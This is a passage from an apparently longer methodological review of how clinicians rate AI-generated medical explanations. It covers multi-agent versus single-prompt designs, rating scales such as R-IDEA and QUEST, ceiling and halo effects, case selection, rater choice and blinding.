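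These calculations treat the reviews as independent, although six experts wrote all 109 of them, an average of 18 each. If one expert disliked long explanations, that preference would affect many ratings, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than calculated. A fully paired comparison would reduce this problem, because each expert's strictness would affect both designs equally. Gabrielli and colleagues say that each expert judged both designs on the same case, but the counts are uneven, so at least 17 reviews cannot have a matching review of the other design from the same model.

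### Whether the experts could recognise the design

Gabrielli and colleagues call their evaluation "anonymous" but do not say whether the experts knew which design had produced each explanation. "Anonymous" may only mean that nobody recorded the experts' names. Even with the labels removed, the experts could have recognized the design from the explanation itself. The synthesizer's instructions require it to cite the available charts as numbered figures. The coder's charts of correlations or rolling variability also look different from an ordinary plot of vital signs, and the baseline could not make its own charts.

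Such recognition would matter more for the average effect of the design than for the interaction between design and model. An expert who distrusted elaborate AI systems would probably rate the multi-agent version lower whichever model ran it, so this distrust cannot easily explain why ratings rose for some models and fell for others. Differences in the charts might explain it. Experts found Claude's charts much harder to read in the multi-agent version, while those of GPT 5.2 and MedGemma became slightly easier to read.

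### Is thinking the reason?

GPT 5.2 belongs in the non-thinking group because of how it was set up in this study, but it can also reason before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, users choose how much the model reasons, and the default is none. They can adjust its temperature, which controls how random the output is, only when reasoning is off. Gabrielli and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2 for every model except Claude, so GPT 5.2 almost certainly ran without reasoning.

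The result depends on which models are classed as thinking models. If GPT 5.2 were included, that group's drop in relevance would shrink from 14.5 to 6.6 points, and the interaction would shrink from 24.9 to 17.7, which is a little over twice its standard error.

Researchers could also use GPT 5.2 to test the explanation directly, by running both designs with its reasoning switched off and again with it set to high, so that only thinking changed. In the existing comparison, the thinking models also differ from the others in developer, training and probably size, and two thinking models are too few to separate these effects.

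The temperature setting may have hurt Gemini in particular. Gemini ran at 0.2 in both designs and had the largest drop in relevance. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance. The multi-agent design makes many more calls, so an occasional fault has more chances to spoil the result. Low temperature cannot explain Claude's drop, because Claude ran at 1.0, consistent with AWS's *Extended thinking*, which states that users cannot change the temperature while Claude is thinking.

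Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that an external structure can distract a model that already reasons well or lead it to write too much, but they did not test this. Their single prompt called for a complete assessment without intermediate reasoning steps. Gemini and Claude could still reason internally, but Llama could work in stages only in the multi-agent design. One prompt telling Llama to reason step by step before writing might have produced much of the same gain, but the study did not include that condition.

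Another explanation is that strong models have less to gain. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations on tasks such as web browsing and software engineering, using the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. Extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the team found that the single agent's performance was the most reliable predictor of whether coordination would help. They describe the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

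The 45% figure cannot be applied to clinicians' ratings, but the general pattern partly fits Vivaldi. Gemini and Claude started with relevance ratings of 94.4 and 96.2, so they had far more room to fall than to rise. Llama and MedGemma both started lower, at 85. GPT 5.2 does not fit the pattern because it rose from 92.9 to 100, though its starting rating comes from only seven reviews.

Studies that grade the accuracy of final answers don't consistently show that thinking models do worse with several agents. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a multi-agent method had the highest average diagnostic accuracy with every model tested, both reasoning and non-reasoning. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), which used general benchmarks, a multi-agent system gave mixed results until the coordinating agent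 was allowed to think. With that change, a team built on an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single 32-billion-parameter model on a test of everyday research tasks.

### The same reversal with many more test items

In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) tested each design with each model on a larger scale, though outside medicine. Five open models each attempted 200 programming tasks, 200 chess puzzles and 200 mathematics problems, either in a single call or with one of three multi-call designs. Compared with a single call, debate raised Gemma's mathematics score by 11.0 points and lowered GLM's by 9.5. On programming, writing three solutions and selecting one raised GLM's score by 18.0 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 4.0.

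They used mixed-effects models, which account for repeated tests on the same items, and found a strong interaction in all three subjects. They decided to look for it after seeing the results, but chance is unlikely to explain an effect that large. Averaged across the five language models, the effects were much smaller, and no design beat the single call by more than 4.6 points.

The team also tuned each design's prompts automatically, but used only DeepSeek for the tuning. On programming, the tuned single-call prompt raised DeepSeek's score by 10.0 points over the plain task description but lowered GLM's by 10.5. GLM's 18-point gain from choosing among three solutions is relative to that lower score, and the gain over the plain task description is only 7.5 points.

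Giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the prompt may suit one model better than another. Gabrielli and colleagues kept their prompts constant across all five models and do not say which model they used while writing them. This choice of model could explain part of their interaction, and a team could check by tuning both designs separately for each model with equal effort.

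### Better triage at many times the cost

In the Vivaldi results, Gabrielli and colleagues report the experts' ratings and also compare the systems' figures with the hospital's records or with exact calculations. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) sorts patients by urgency, from 1 (needs immediate treatment) to 5 (least urgent). F1 is a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. For the other measures, the table gives the average size of the error, so lower is better.

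| Measure | Thinking: single prompt | Thinking: multi-agent | Non-thinking: single prompt | Non-thinking: multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESI (F1) | 61.0 | 64.6 | 40.7 | 65.4 |
| Pain score (error) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Length of stay (error) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| qSOFA, a sepsis screening score (F1) | 63.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 | 100.0 |
| Shock index (error) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
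| Mean arterial pressure (error) | 11.8 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 |

In the multi-agent design, ordinary code calculates the last three measures, so the near-perfect results on them are unsurprising. The single prompt required the language model to calculate the same quantities from raw readings. A developer could add the code to a single-prompt system and get the same benefit without extra agents.

The ESI level is the model's own judgement, and it improved for both groups. For thinking models, triage improved but experts found the explanations less relevant. A team that measured only triage would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that measured only relevance.

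The improvement in triage may have come from the doctor agent's prompt rather than the agents' discussion. That prompt defines each ESI level, and the published single prompt does not. Adding a few lines to the single prompt might have produced some of the same improvement. However, the doctor prompt also includes typical lengths of stay, and the length-of-stay estimates got worse, so extra guidance did not always help.

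The triage scores may also be based on few cases. Three of the single-prompt scores match fractions of the reconstructed review counts (11 of 27 is 40.7%, 13 of 27 is 48.1% and 14 of 22 is 63.6%), so Gabrielli and colleagues may have scored only the explanations that the experts reviewed. If so, the thinking models' 3.6-point improvement amounts to less than one patient. Most worryingly, the single prompt missed every patient at ESI level 1, the most urgent level. The multi-agent design identified 30% of them but still placed most in a less urgent group.

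The multi-agent design took from 5 times as long as the single prompt with Llama to over 14 times as long with GPT 5.2, and used 13 to 38 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models process. With GPT 5.2 it averaged 478 seconds, nearly eight minutes, per case. Much of that time went on a trivial error. The coder agent kept writing the symbol ≤ where Python requires <=, and its programs failed until it corrected them.

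Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proposed rule, the non-thinking models' gains do not show that communication between agents helped, because the single prompt used far fewer resources. The thinking models' results are easier to interpret. Their single-prompt explanations scored higher with a small fraction of the tokens, so greater token use cannot explain the higher scores.

### Dual-Inf and its four base models

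In *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of reasoning on the same model, then repeated the comparison on other models. They wanted better explanations for differential diagnoses, the lists of conditions that could account for a patient's symptoms. Physicians wrote reference diagnoses and explanations for 570 short case descriptions from medical exercises.

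Their method, Dual-Inf, uses one module to go from the symptoms to possible diagnoses and a second to list the symptoms usually seen with each diagnosis. A third module compares their outputs, removes wrong explanations and adds missing ones. Any diagnosis with fewer than three supporting explanations goes back to the first module, for up to five rounds. The strongest competing method, self-consistency, generates five lines of reasoning and keeps the most consistent diagnoses and explanations.

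An LLM judge compared the explanations with the physicians' versions. It judged 44.6% of GPT-4's explanations correct with Dual-Inf and 33.4% with self-consistency. For GPT-4o, the figures were 48.8% and 40.8%. Dual-Inf also led on Llama3-70B and on a medical version of that model. GPT-4 with Dual-Inf scored higher than the newer GPT-4o with self-consistency, so the method mattered more here than the choice between those two models.

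Unlike Vivaldi's advantage, Dual-Inf's did not reverse on any of the four models tested. None of the four was a thinking model, so the result agrees with Vivaldi's for non-thinking models and leaves open whether Dual-Inf's advantage would hold for thinking models. Dual-Inf could also use more calls than self-consistency, up to 15 if every round runs all three modules, compared with five lines of reasoning.

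Clinicians rated explanations for 100 of the cases, all written with GPT-4. On completeness, Dual-Inf received 21 scores of 4 out of 5 and self-consistency received 3. On usefulness, the counts were 25 and 10. The main article does not mention blinding. Because the clinicians saw explanations from only one base model, their ratings cannot show whether the preference for Dual-Inf depends on the model. Dividing the same 100 cases among all four models, with 25 each, could have tested this without adding cases.

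The three-explanation rule may account for some of the higher completeness scores. A system that sends back any diagnosis with fewer than three reasons will tend to list more reasons. Zhou and colleagues could have tested this by also asking the simpler methods for at least three reasons per diagnosis.

### When every part of the system changes

Other studies swap whole systems instead of changing one factor at a time. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-Generated Radiology Impressions*, studied 200 reports of CT scans from cancer patients. Each report ends with an impression, a short summary of what the findings mean. They compared the radiologist's original impression with two machine-written ones. One came from a specialised product that the company Rad AI had trained on two to five years of the same radiologists' reports. The other came from GPT-4.1, a general model,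 with a detailed prompt but no such training. Both systems received the same findings, reason for the scan and imaging details.

Ten clinicians rated the impressions without being told the source: the four radiologists who had written the original reports, three independent radiologists and three oncologists. Both groups of radiologists clearly preferred the originals and the specialised product to GPT-4.1. The independent radiologists chose the specialised product 30 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1, and had no meaningful preference between the product and the human originals. The oncologists showed no significant preference among the three sources.

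The independent radiologists rated GPT-4.1 and the specialised product almost equally for correctness, with averages of 2.88 and 2.85 on a three-point scale, so the ratings don't support the conclusion that specialised training makes a model better at interpreting scans. The large gap was in conciseness, where GPT-4.1 averaged 1.36 and the specialised product 2.80. GPT-4.1 wrote 75 words on average and the specialised product 34. Radiologists may mostly have been rejecting long impressions, and a word limit in the prompt might have removed much of the difference.

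The specialised product had also been trained on these radiologists' habits, and it used a different model and several extra processing steps. Any of these could have contributed. To separate their effects, the team would have needed to test crossed versions, for example the same base model with and without the local training, each with and without a word limit.

Rad AI funded the study by Phadke and colleagues. Five of the authors are or were employees who may hold shares in the company, and two more have contracts with it. The paper states that the funder had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript, yet authors affiliated with Rad AI carried out the statistical analysis, and one of them wrote the first draft. The blinded ratings offer some protection against bias in the scoring, but not against bias from earlier choices, such as testing the company's trained product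 against a general model that had no examples of the radiologists' style and no strict length limit.

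## The rating form, the cases and the raters

In the study of cancer CT reports, the independent radiologists gave GPT-4.1 and the specialised product almost equal marks for correctness but very different marks for conciseness. If the form had covered only correctness, the two systems would have scored about the same. Interpretive quality has no natural unit, so the result of a comparison depends on the items on the form, the cases and the raters.

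### Facts, interpretation and style

An explanation of a damaged knee can be flawed in several ways. It may report narrowing that the X-ray does not show, which is a factual error. It may describe the findings correctly but conclude from a low pain score that the joint needs no follow-up, which is an error of interpretation. Or it may take six paragraphs to reach a sensible conclusion when the doctor has time to read only one. A single "quality" score does not distinguish between these faults.

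Tam and colleagues sorted the items in the 142 studies they reviewed into 17 dimensions under five principles. The QUEST framework takes its name from the initials of these principles, which cover the quality of the information, understanding, expression, safety and trust. The table below regroups the dimensions by what a rater has to judge. This grouping is new and not part of QUEST.

| What the rater judges | QUEST dimensions |
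|---|---|
| Facts | accuracy, currency, fabrication or plagiarism |
| Interpretation | understanding, reasoning, relevance, comprehensiveness, agreement |
| Style | clarity, empathy |
| Likely effects and overall reaction | usefulness, harm, bias, trust, satisfaction |
| The system's habits | consistency, awareness of its own limits |

Some dimensions fit more than one row. Agreement covers both whether an explanation matches established facts and whether it contradicts itself, so a low mark could mean either problem. Raters cannot judge consistency from one explanation because they need answers to several similar questions.

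Reasoning is the dimension closest to interpretive quality, but the sample question for it is weak. Raters look for "any evidence of correct reasoning steps", so one sound step in a long, otherwise bad argument is enough for a yes. Tam and colleagues recommend a checklist that defines every answer option, and found that few studies had published one.

In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues (2026) used QUEST to compare two prompting designs. Three language models summarised both parts of an expert consensus on rehabilitation after knee meniscus injuries, once from a single instruction and once from a prompt that set out reasoning steps. Three human experts also wrote summaries. Three other physiotherapists, who did not know the source of each summary, gave it one score from 1 to 5 for each QUEST principle.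 The scores were generally high, with no significant differences.

This form could easily have hidden a difference between the designs. The score for quality of information covered both accuracy and comprehensiveness, so an accurate summary with gaps and a complete summary with errors could both receive a 4. The stepwise prompt asked for bullet points and the single instruction did not, which could have affected the score for expression. Each design also produced only two summaries per model, far too few to show that the designs are equally good.

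### R-IDEA, item by item

The R-IDEA scale measures how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning in an admission note. Schaye, Miller and colleagues created it to give trainees feedback (*Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, 2021). Researchers increasingly use it to grade language models, according to *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026).

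| Part of the note | Points | How to earn them |
|---|---|---|
| I: interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and precise clinical terms such as "volume overload" |
| D: differential diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 if the list is implied, vague ("cardiac") or only implicitly ranked; 2 if the note states and ranks it explicitly |
| E: explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 for one objective finding; 2 for two or more |
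| A: explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | 1 for one objective finding about at least one alternative; 2 for two or more |

The maximum score is 10, and a score of 6 or more counts as high quality. In 252 notes by 30 trainees, the average was 5.75, and only 53% of the notes reached 6. Trainees did well on the summary, averaging 3.37 out of 4, but averaged only 0.49 out of 2 for explaining alternatives.

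A very short note can earn all ten points:

> A 68-year-old smoker has had acute chest pain for two hours. A heart attack is most likely, given the ECG changes and raised troponin. A clot in the lung is less likely, because oxygen levels are normal and the legs are not swollen.

Suppose this patient's blood pressure also differs markedly between the two arms, which can be a sign of a torn aorta. Clot-dissolving drugs, a treatment for some heart attacks, could then be fatal. The note omits this difference but still meets every condition for a 10.

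Schaye and colleagues did not have the patients' full records, so they used R-IDEA to rate whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. They expected supervisors who used the scale in practice to judge both. Researchers who use R-IDEA to compare AI explanations therefore need a separate check for wrong or missing facts.

An earlier comparison on 20 simulated cases shows why. HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4 had a median R-IDEA score of 10, compared with 9 for senior physicians and 8 for residents. But GPT-4 also had more instances of incorrect reasoning than the doctors, according to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist.

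### When nearly every score is perfect

A ceiling effect occurs when so many explanations get the top score that the scale cannot separate good ones from better ones. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the same 20 cases to o1-preview, an early OpenAI thinking model. The model responded at four stages of each case. Two physicians scored the 80 responses, and a third settled disagreements.

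| Author of the response | Perfect R-IDEA scores out of 80 |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 |
| GPT-4 | 47 |
| Senior physicians | 28 |
| Residents | 16 |

The figure of 78 is unchanged in the published version in *Science*, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The scores for GPT-4 and the doctors come from the earlier study, so differences between the two sets of graders may account for part of the gap. The prompt for o1-preview also included instructions to summarise the problem, rank the possible diagnoses and justify them, which closely match what R-IDEA rewards.

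A team that used R-IDEA to compare several configurations built on o1-preview could detect little improvement. Only two of the 80 responses scored below 10. Even if both had scored zero, the average would have been 9.75, so no new architecture could raise it by more than 0.25 points. The scale could still reveal a configuration that made the explanations much worse. Models have improved a great deal since o1-preview, so a team working today would probably have even less room to detect improvement.

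Other measures left more room for scores to differ. At the first stage of these cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the doctors listed. R-IDEA scores can also differ between systems on other cases. In *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models* (2024), a trained version of GPT-4 had a median score of 8.5 on ten rheumatology cases, and an untrained version had 7.5.

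Removing the cap on points creates a different problem by favouring long lists, which a system with several agents may produce simply because each agent adds something. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd about the *Science* paper, criticises another of that paper's scoring schemes, which covers patient management. One question about unexplained weight loss offers 19 points across 22 lines, and unnecessary or wrong tests lose no points. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does screening for food insecurity. R-IDEA gives no points for a third supporting finding, so long lists gain less, but good responses reach the maximum quickly.

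Ordinary five-point scales can reach a ceiling too. In keratoconus, the cornea thins and bulges, and doctors need to detect it before laser eye surgery because the operation can make it worse. Wang and Qin (2026), in *Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography*, tested a system that writes reports on corneal measurements. Two specialists rated 20 reports, with these average scores out of 5:

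| Dimension | Average |
|---|---|
| Logical clarity | 4.8 |
| Traceability of reasoning | 4.7 |
| Clinical usefulness | 4.8 |
| Overall impression | 4.8 |

The same two specialists had set the diagnostic labels the team used to measure the system's accuracy. A specialist who has already diagnosed early keratoconus will probably find a report logical if it reaches the same diagnosis. Wang and Qin acknowledge that some bias may remain, although the specialists rated the reports blinded and in random order. The specialists also rated only one configuration, so nobody can tell whether a simpler system would also have scored 4.8.

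When an explanation already has the top score, the ratings can't show that another one is better, so they understate real differences. Suppose that configuration B writes better explanations than A for 10 of 40 patients, by one point each. B's average should be 0.25 higher. But if A already has a 5, the top score, for eight of those ten, only two improvements can show, and B's average is only 0.05 higher, which looks like chance with a few dozen cases.

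The full distribution of scores may show more than the average or median. In *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions* (2023), five of the six raters gave both models a 5 for clinical reasoning more often than any other score. The medians were close, at 4.67 for GPT-4 and 4.5 for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's worst explanations were rated much lower than GPT-4's. A quarter of ChatGPT's scores were 2.33 or lower, while a quarter of GPT-4's were 4.5 or lower.

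### One impression behind several scores

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a text influences their score for each quality. A doctor who likes a fluent report may also rate its reasoning highly without checking the steps.

Halo effects can hide a trade-off between configurations. Suppose a debate improves an explanation's reasoning but makes the text too long. Raters who score each item separately would give it a higher score for reasoning and a lower one for concision. Raters who rely on a general impression might leave both scores unchanged, and the team would conclude that the debate had no effect.

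A halo effect could explain the nearly identical keratoconus scores, but so could reports that were good in every respect. The Vivaldi results are similarly ambiguous. All four average ratings moved in the same direction within each group of models, and for the thinking models, the multi-agent design averaged 83.3 on factuality, justification and trust. A few explanations that failed on everything could also have caused this.

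A team can test for a halo effect by taking a clear explanation and changing one laboratory value so that the conclusion no longer follows, while leaving the style alone. If the clarity score falls along with the reasoning score, the raters' general impression is probably affecting both. To reduce the effect, raters can score one quality across all the explanations before scoring the next, though this takes longer because they have to read each text several times.

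### Scores, approval and direct choice

The knee study collected both a score from 1 to 5 and a yes-or-no judgement of clinical acceptability. A third option is to show raters two explanations of the same case and ask which is better.

An absolute score measures how good a rater thinks an explanation is, whatever the alternatives, so it can be used to set a minimum standard and track a system over time. But two doctors who think equally well of an explanation may give it different scores, and the step from 2 to 3 may matter far more to a patient than the step from 4 to 5. Absolute scores are also prone to the ceiling effects described above.

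Approval measures whether an explanation meets a standard, which is often what a hospital wants to know. The standard has to be specific, because "acceptable" could mean safe for an experienced colleague to read or good enough to enter in the record without changes, and the approval rate could differ a lot between these. Approval also discards most of the detail. Turning barely acceptable explanations into excellent ones doesn't change the approval rate, but a configuration that moves a few explanations from just below the standard to just above it appears to have improved a lot.

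Pairwise choice measures preference and can detect small differences between two explanations that would both score 5. It doesn't show whether either is good enough to use, or how much better the winner is. A configuration that is only very slightly better on every case could win every comparison. The number of judgements also grows quickly, because k configurations give k(k − 1)/2 pairs per case. Comparing the knee study's four rated configurations would take six judgements per patient.

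Ties can change how a pairwise result looks. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) had physicians compare explanations by the team's own model, MedGuideX-9B, with those by GPT-5.0.

| Quality | MedGuideX better | GPT-5.0 better | Same | MedGuideX win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the case evidence | 17 | 3 | 20 | 85.0% |
| Validity of reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 | 79.3% |
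| Completeness | 36 | 3 | 1 | 92.3% |
| Conciseness | 17 | 16 | 7 | 51.5% |

MedGuideX won 85% of the decided comparisons on evidence, but half of all the judgements were ties. Physicians preferred it in 17 of 40 judgements, or 42.5%. Both percentages are correct, and a reader needs the number of ties to interpret either. ("Faithfulness" here means sticking to the facts of the case, not reflecting how the model reached its answer.)

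These physicians strongly preferred MedGuideX for completeness but were almost evenly split on conciseness, so they did not simply give every point to the text they liked. The form defined each quality, which may have helped them judge the qualities separately. For conciseness, for example, the instruction was not to reward brevity that left out important reasoning.

A sensible form for comparing configurations would combine a pairwise choice with a yes-or-no question about each explanation. The choice can reveal a small improvement, and the yes-or-no answers show whether the better version is fit for use.

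### An item with anchored levels

Anchors describe what each score means. Lindskog and colleagues used them for questions with a false premise, such as whether every patient can put full weight on the leg from the first day after a meniscus repair. An answer that accepted the premise scored 0, a vague correction scored 1, and a clear rejection with the right advice scored 2. Raters can apply these descriptions more easily than a scale from "worst" to "best".

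Anchors seem to help raters agree. Schaye and colleagues got an ICC of 0.55 with the original IDEA tool, which had no detailed anchors, and 0.84 with the anchored version. But the first figure comes from only 15 notes, and the raters had spent three rounds discussing their disagreements before they used the anchored version.

A form could, for example, use the item below to measure whether an explanation reconciles conflicting evidence. The X-ray shows a badly damaged knee, the patient reports pain of 2 out of 10, and the record lists daily naproxen, a painkiller.

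| Score | What the explanation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves out one of the conflicting findings | "The joint is badly damaged. Consider stronger pain relief." |
| 1 | Reports both findings but not the conflict | "The joint is badly damaged. Pain is 2 out of 10." |
| 2 | Points out the conflict but gives no sound reason for it | "Pain is lower than the damage would predict." |
| 3 | Gives a sound reason based on this patient's record | "Pain is lower than the damage would predict, perhaps because the patient takes naproxen every day." |
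| 4 | Also gives another plausible reason and a way to tell them apart | The previous text, plus: "The patient may also be avoiding stairs. Ask about pain on stairs and before the daily dose." |
| Not applicable | The case contains no conflict | |

A medically unsound reason scores at most 2, so a system cannot raise its score by adding bad reasons. Raters score errors in the patient's data under a separate accuracy item. The form includes a "not applicable" option because many knees have pain that matches their damage, and scoring those cases would only make the result less clear.

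A developer could raise the number of 4s on this item by instructing an agent always to offer two reasons and a follow-up question, which would not necessarily make its explanations wiser. If one configuration's prompt contains such an instruction, the others should too. The team should also try the form on a few explanations first. If most score 4, the levels or the cases are too easy.

### Choosing the cases

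Clinicians who see a wrong diagnosis will probably mark down the reasoning that led to it. To rate reasoning separately from accuracy, Shen and colleagues used only cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They took 30 such cases from MedCaseReasoning, a collection of published case reports. Two physicians each judged 20 cases, including ten that both judged, for the 40 judgements in the table above.

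The team selected from the correctly diagnosed cases in a way that explicitly favoured MedGuideX's explanations on the four qualities the physicians then judged. MedGuideX's explanation also had to be at least 500 characters long and cover at least as many of the reference reasoning steps as GPT-5.0's. The last condition removed every case in which GPT-5.0 had covered more steps, so the selection accounts for some of the 36-to-3 result on completeness. The physicians did not know which model had written each explanation, but this blinding does not correct for the biased selection.

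Shen and colleagues disclose this selection and say that the preferences apply only to the selected cases. They also report an automatic comparison on the benchmark, in which MedGuideX covered 62.8% of the reference steps and GPT-5.0 covered 50.8%. MedGuideX may therefore be more complete, but the physicians' votes cannot measure by how much.

Even a random sample of the cases that both models diagnosed correctly would exclude at least 59% of the 897 test cases, because MedGuideX diagnosed only 41% correctly and GPT-5.0 diagnosed 55%. The excluded cases include all those in which a model defended a wrong diagnosis. In those cases, a good explanation might show the doctor where the reasoning is weak, while a poor one might make the error more convincing.

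A better plan is to sample at random from four groups: cases that both systems got right, cases that only the first got right, cases that only the second got right, and cases that both got wrong. The team can then report the ratings for each group separately. The cases that both got right still allow a comparison of reasoning without differences in accuracy, and the other groups show how each system explains its mistakes.

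The study also needs enough cases in which the design could make a difference. In the knee study, the debate should help mainly when a patient's pain doesn't match the joint damage, so testing it requires many such patients. If they make up half of the study but a tenth of the clinic's patients, the team should report their results separately and reweight the overall average to match the clinic's patient mix.

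Cases that stop early in the diagnostic process may leave more room for improvement. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases and found that they were weakest at listing the possible diagnoses and better at the final diagnosis and management. If a case stops before the decisive test result, a system has to weigh several possibilities, and its explanation has more to get right.

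### Choosing the clinicians

Tam and colleagues recommend evaluators who represent the system's users. If the cancer CT study had recruited only radiologists or only oncologists, it would have missed that one specialty had a clear preference and the other did not. For the knee explanations, a rheumatologist might notice a weak argument about inflammation, and a general practitioner could better judge whether the advice can be used in a short appointment.

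Experience may matter in a similar way. Senior doctors can probably spot a wrong step that a trainee would accept, but trainees may rely on the explanation most. A study could have specialists judge the reasoning and the intended users judge clarity and usefulness.

*Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses* (Blankson, 2026) looked for differences in physicians' preferences by region and experience. In an online survey, 52 physicians each saw three medical questions from Reddit and ranked three anonymous answers to each, one by GPT-4.0, one by Meta AI and one by a verified physician. GPT-4.0 had the best average rank (1.63), followed by Meta AI (1.83) and the verified physicians (2.53).

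The human answers came last in every region and experience group. The largest regional groups gave GPT-4.0 similar average ranks, 1.55 from 25 physicians in North America and 1.59 from 13 in Africa. Eight physicians in Asia gave it 1.91. Among the nine physicians with more than 15 years in practice, the AI answers had an average rank of 1.75 and the human answers 2.62.

Blankson also reports that Meta AI slightly led in Europe and the Americas, but each of these groups contained one physician. The European average for Meta AI is 1.33 in the abstract and 1.67 in the main text. The abstract's figure for the Americas is 1.75, which cannot be the average of one physician's three rankings. Blankson ran no statistical tests between the groups because they were so small. The survey therefore offers some evidence that the preference for AI answers is widespread, but almost none about how regions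 differ.

Recruitment could also have affected the result. Physicians passed on to colleagues an invitation that described the study as a comparison of AI with doctors, so people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. More than half of the raters had been in practice for less than five years. They ranked each answer on accuracy and responsiveness together, so the rankings cannot show whether they preferred the AI's medical content or its style.

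Region can also matter for clinical reasons. Shen and colleagues trained their model only on guidelines from US sources because recommendations vary between countries. A physician elsewhere might reject a treatment plan that correctly follows US guidance. The form should state which guidelines apply, or the team should recruit raters who work under them.

Raters should also be independent of the work they grade. Lindskog and colleagues had three experts write the human summaries and three others score them, which avoids the overlap in the keratoconus study. But all six co-wrote the paper, and outside raters would have had less of a stake in the outcome.

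To compare regions or specialties, a team needs several raters from each, because extra ratings from one doctor add information only about that doctor. Every rater should judge all the configurations, so that one rater's strictness affects every configuration's scores.

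## Hiding which system wrote the explanation

Even when every clinician rates every configuration, a clinician who distrusts one configuration lowers only that configuration's scores. If several raters share the distrust, averaging their scores will not remove its effect. Researchers blind raters to prevent this, which requires more than hiding the configurations' names.

### Blinding step by step

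In the hypothetical kidney clinic, three specialists score 80 explanations, two for each of 40 patients. Someone who takes no part in the rating removes the configuration names and gives each explanation its own random code. Labels such as "System 1" and "System 2" would also hide the names, but they would let raters form an opinion of each system. A specialist annoyed by System 2's first few explanations might then score its later ones more harshly.

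The order should be random for each patient, with each configuration coming first for 20 of the 40. Raters get tired, and they tend to judge the second text against the one they have just read. If configuration B always came second, these effects would look like a difference in quality.

Next, the clinic gives all the explanations the same font, headings and number of decimal places, and removes wording that identifies the author. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) did this with five AI products' answers to ten questions about bone stress injuries, a kind of overuse damage common in runners. They standardized the format, cut each product's typical opening and closing phrases, and left out the reference lists before five experts scored the answers.

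Even after this cleaning, the experts gave Claude's answers a median clarity score of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the other four products. The blinding could still have worked, because it should remove the influence of the name but leave real differences in the text, and Claude's answers may have been harder to read.

Finally, the clinic can schedule a patient's two explanations for rating sessions on different days. Specialists then rate each explanation on its own and are less likely to notice that the texts come in two types. Every session needs equal numbers of explanations from both configurations, because raters' standards can drift from week to week. With separate sessions, however, the clinic can't ask specialists to choose between a patient's two explanations.

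### What still gives the source away

Different features reveal the source when raters compare AI with human text and when they compare two configurations of one system.

| Feature | AI against human | Two configurations of one system |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and abbreviations | Often differ | Usually the same |
| Tone | Often differs | Similar, because the same model writes both |
| Length | May differ in either direction | Often greater when several agents contribute |
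| Structure | Tidy lists against loose prose | One part per agent against a single argument |
| Charts | Depend on the task | May come only from the design with a charting tool |
| Traces of the process | Personal remarks by the doctor | Mentions of a disagreement or second opinion |

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' answers from an online health platform with answers by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The 98 members of the public who took part each judged ten answers. They named the source correctly only 50% to 53% of the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Human text can still be very easy to spot in principle. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's advice on taping fingers contains several typing errors, including "circulaiton", while GPT-3's advice contains none.

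In the knee study, one model wrote all the rated explanations, so spelling and tone would reveal little. But an explanation from A3, the configuration with a triggered debate, might describe a conflict between the imaging and pain findings and how it was settled. It might also cite more numbers than the others. Ahadian and colleagues prepared blinded review packets for the clinicians, but removing every label would still leave these clues in the text.

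They would also make raters most likely to recognise A3 in the discordant cases that trigger a debate, and these cases matter most to the comparison.

Recognizing which system wrote an explanation can bias raters differently in the two comparisons. Most clinicians already have an opinion about AI and doctors, so they may immediately score a text higher or lower if it looks machine-written. Few raters have an opinion about three agents versus one, except the developers, who know which design is new and probably hope it wins. The other raters could still come to prefer one type of text during the study and start scoring the type instead of the individual explanation.

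### When the format belongs to the design

In the emergency medicine study by Gabrielli and colleagues, the charts could help raters recognise the multi-agent design. Removing them would remove that clue, but raters would then score an explanation that lacks part of what the extra agents were meant to produce and that no doctor would receive in practice.

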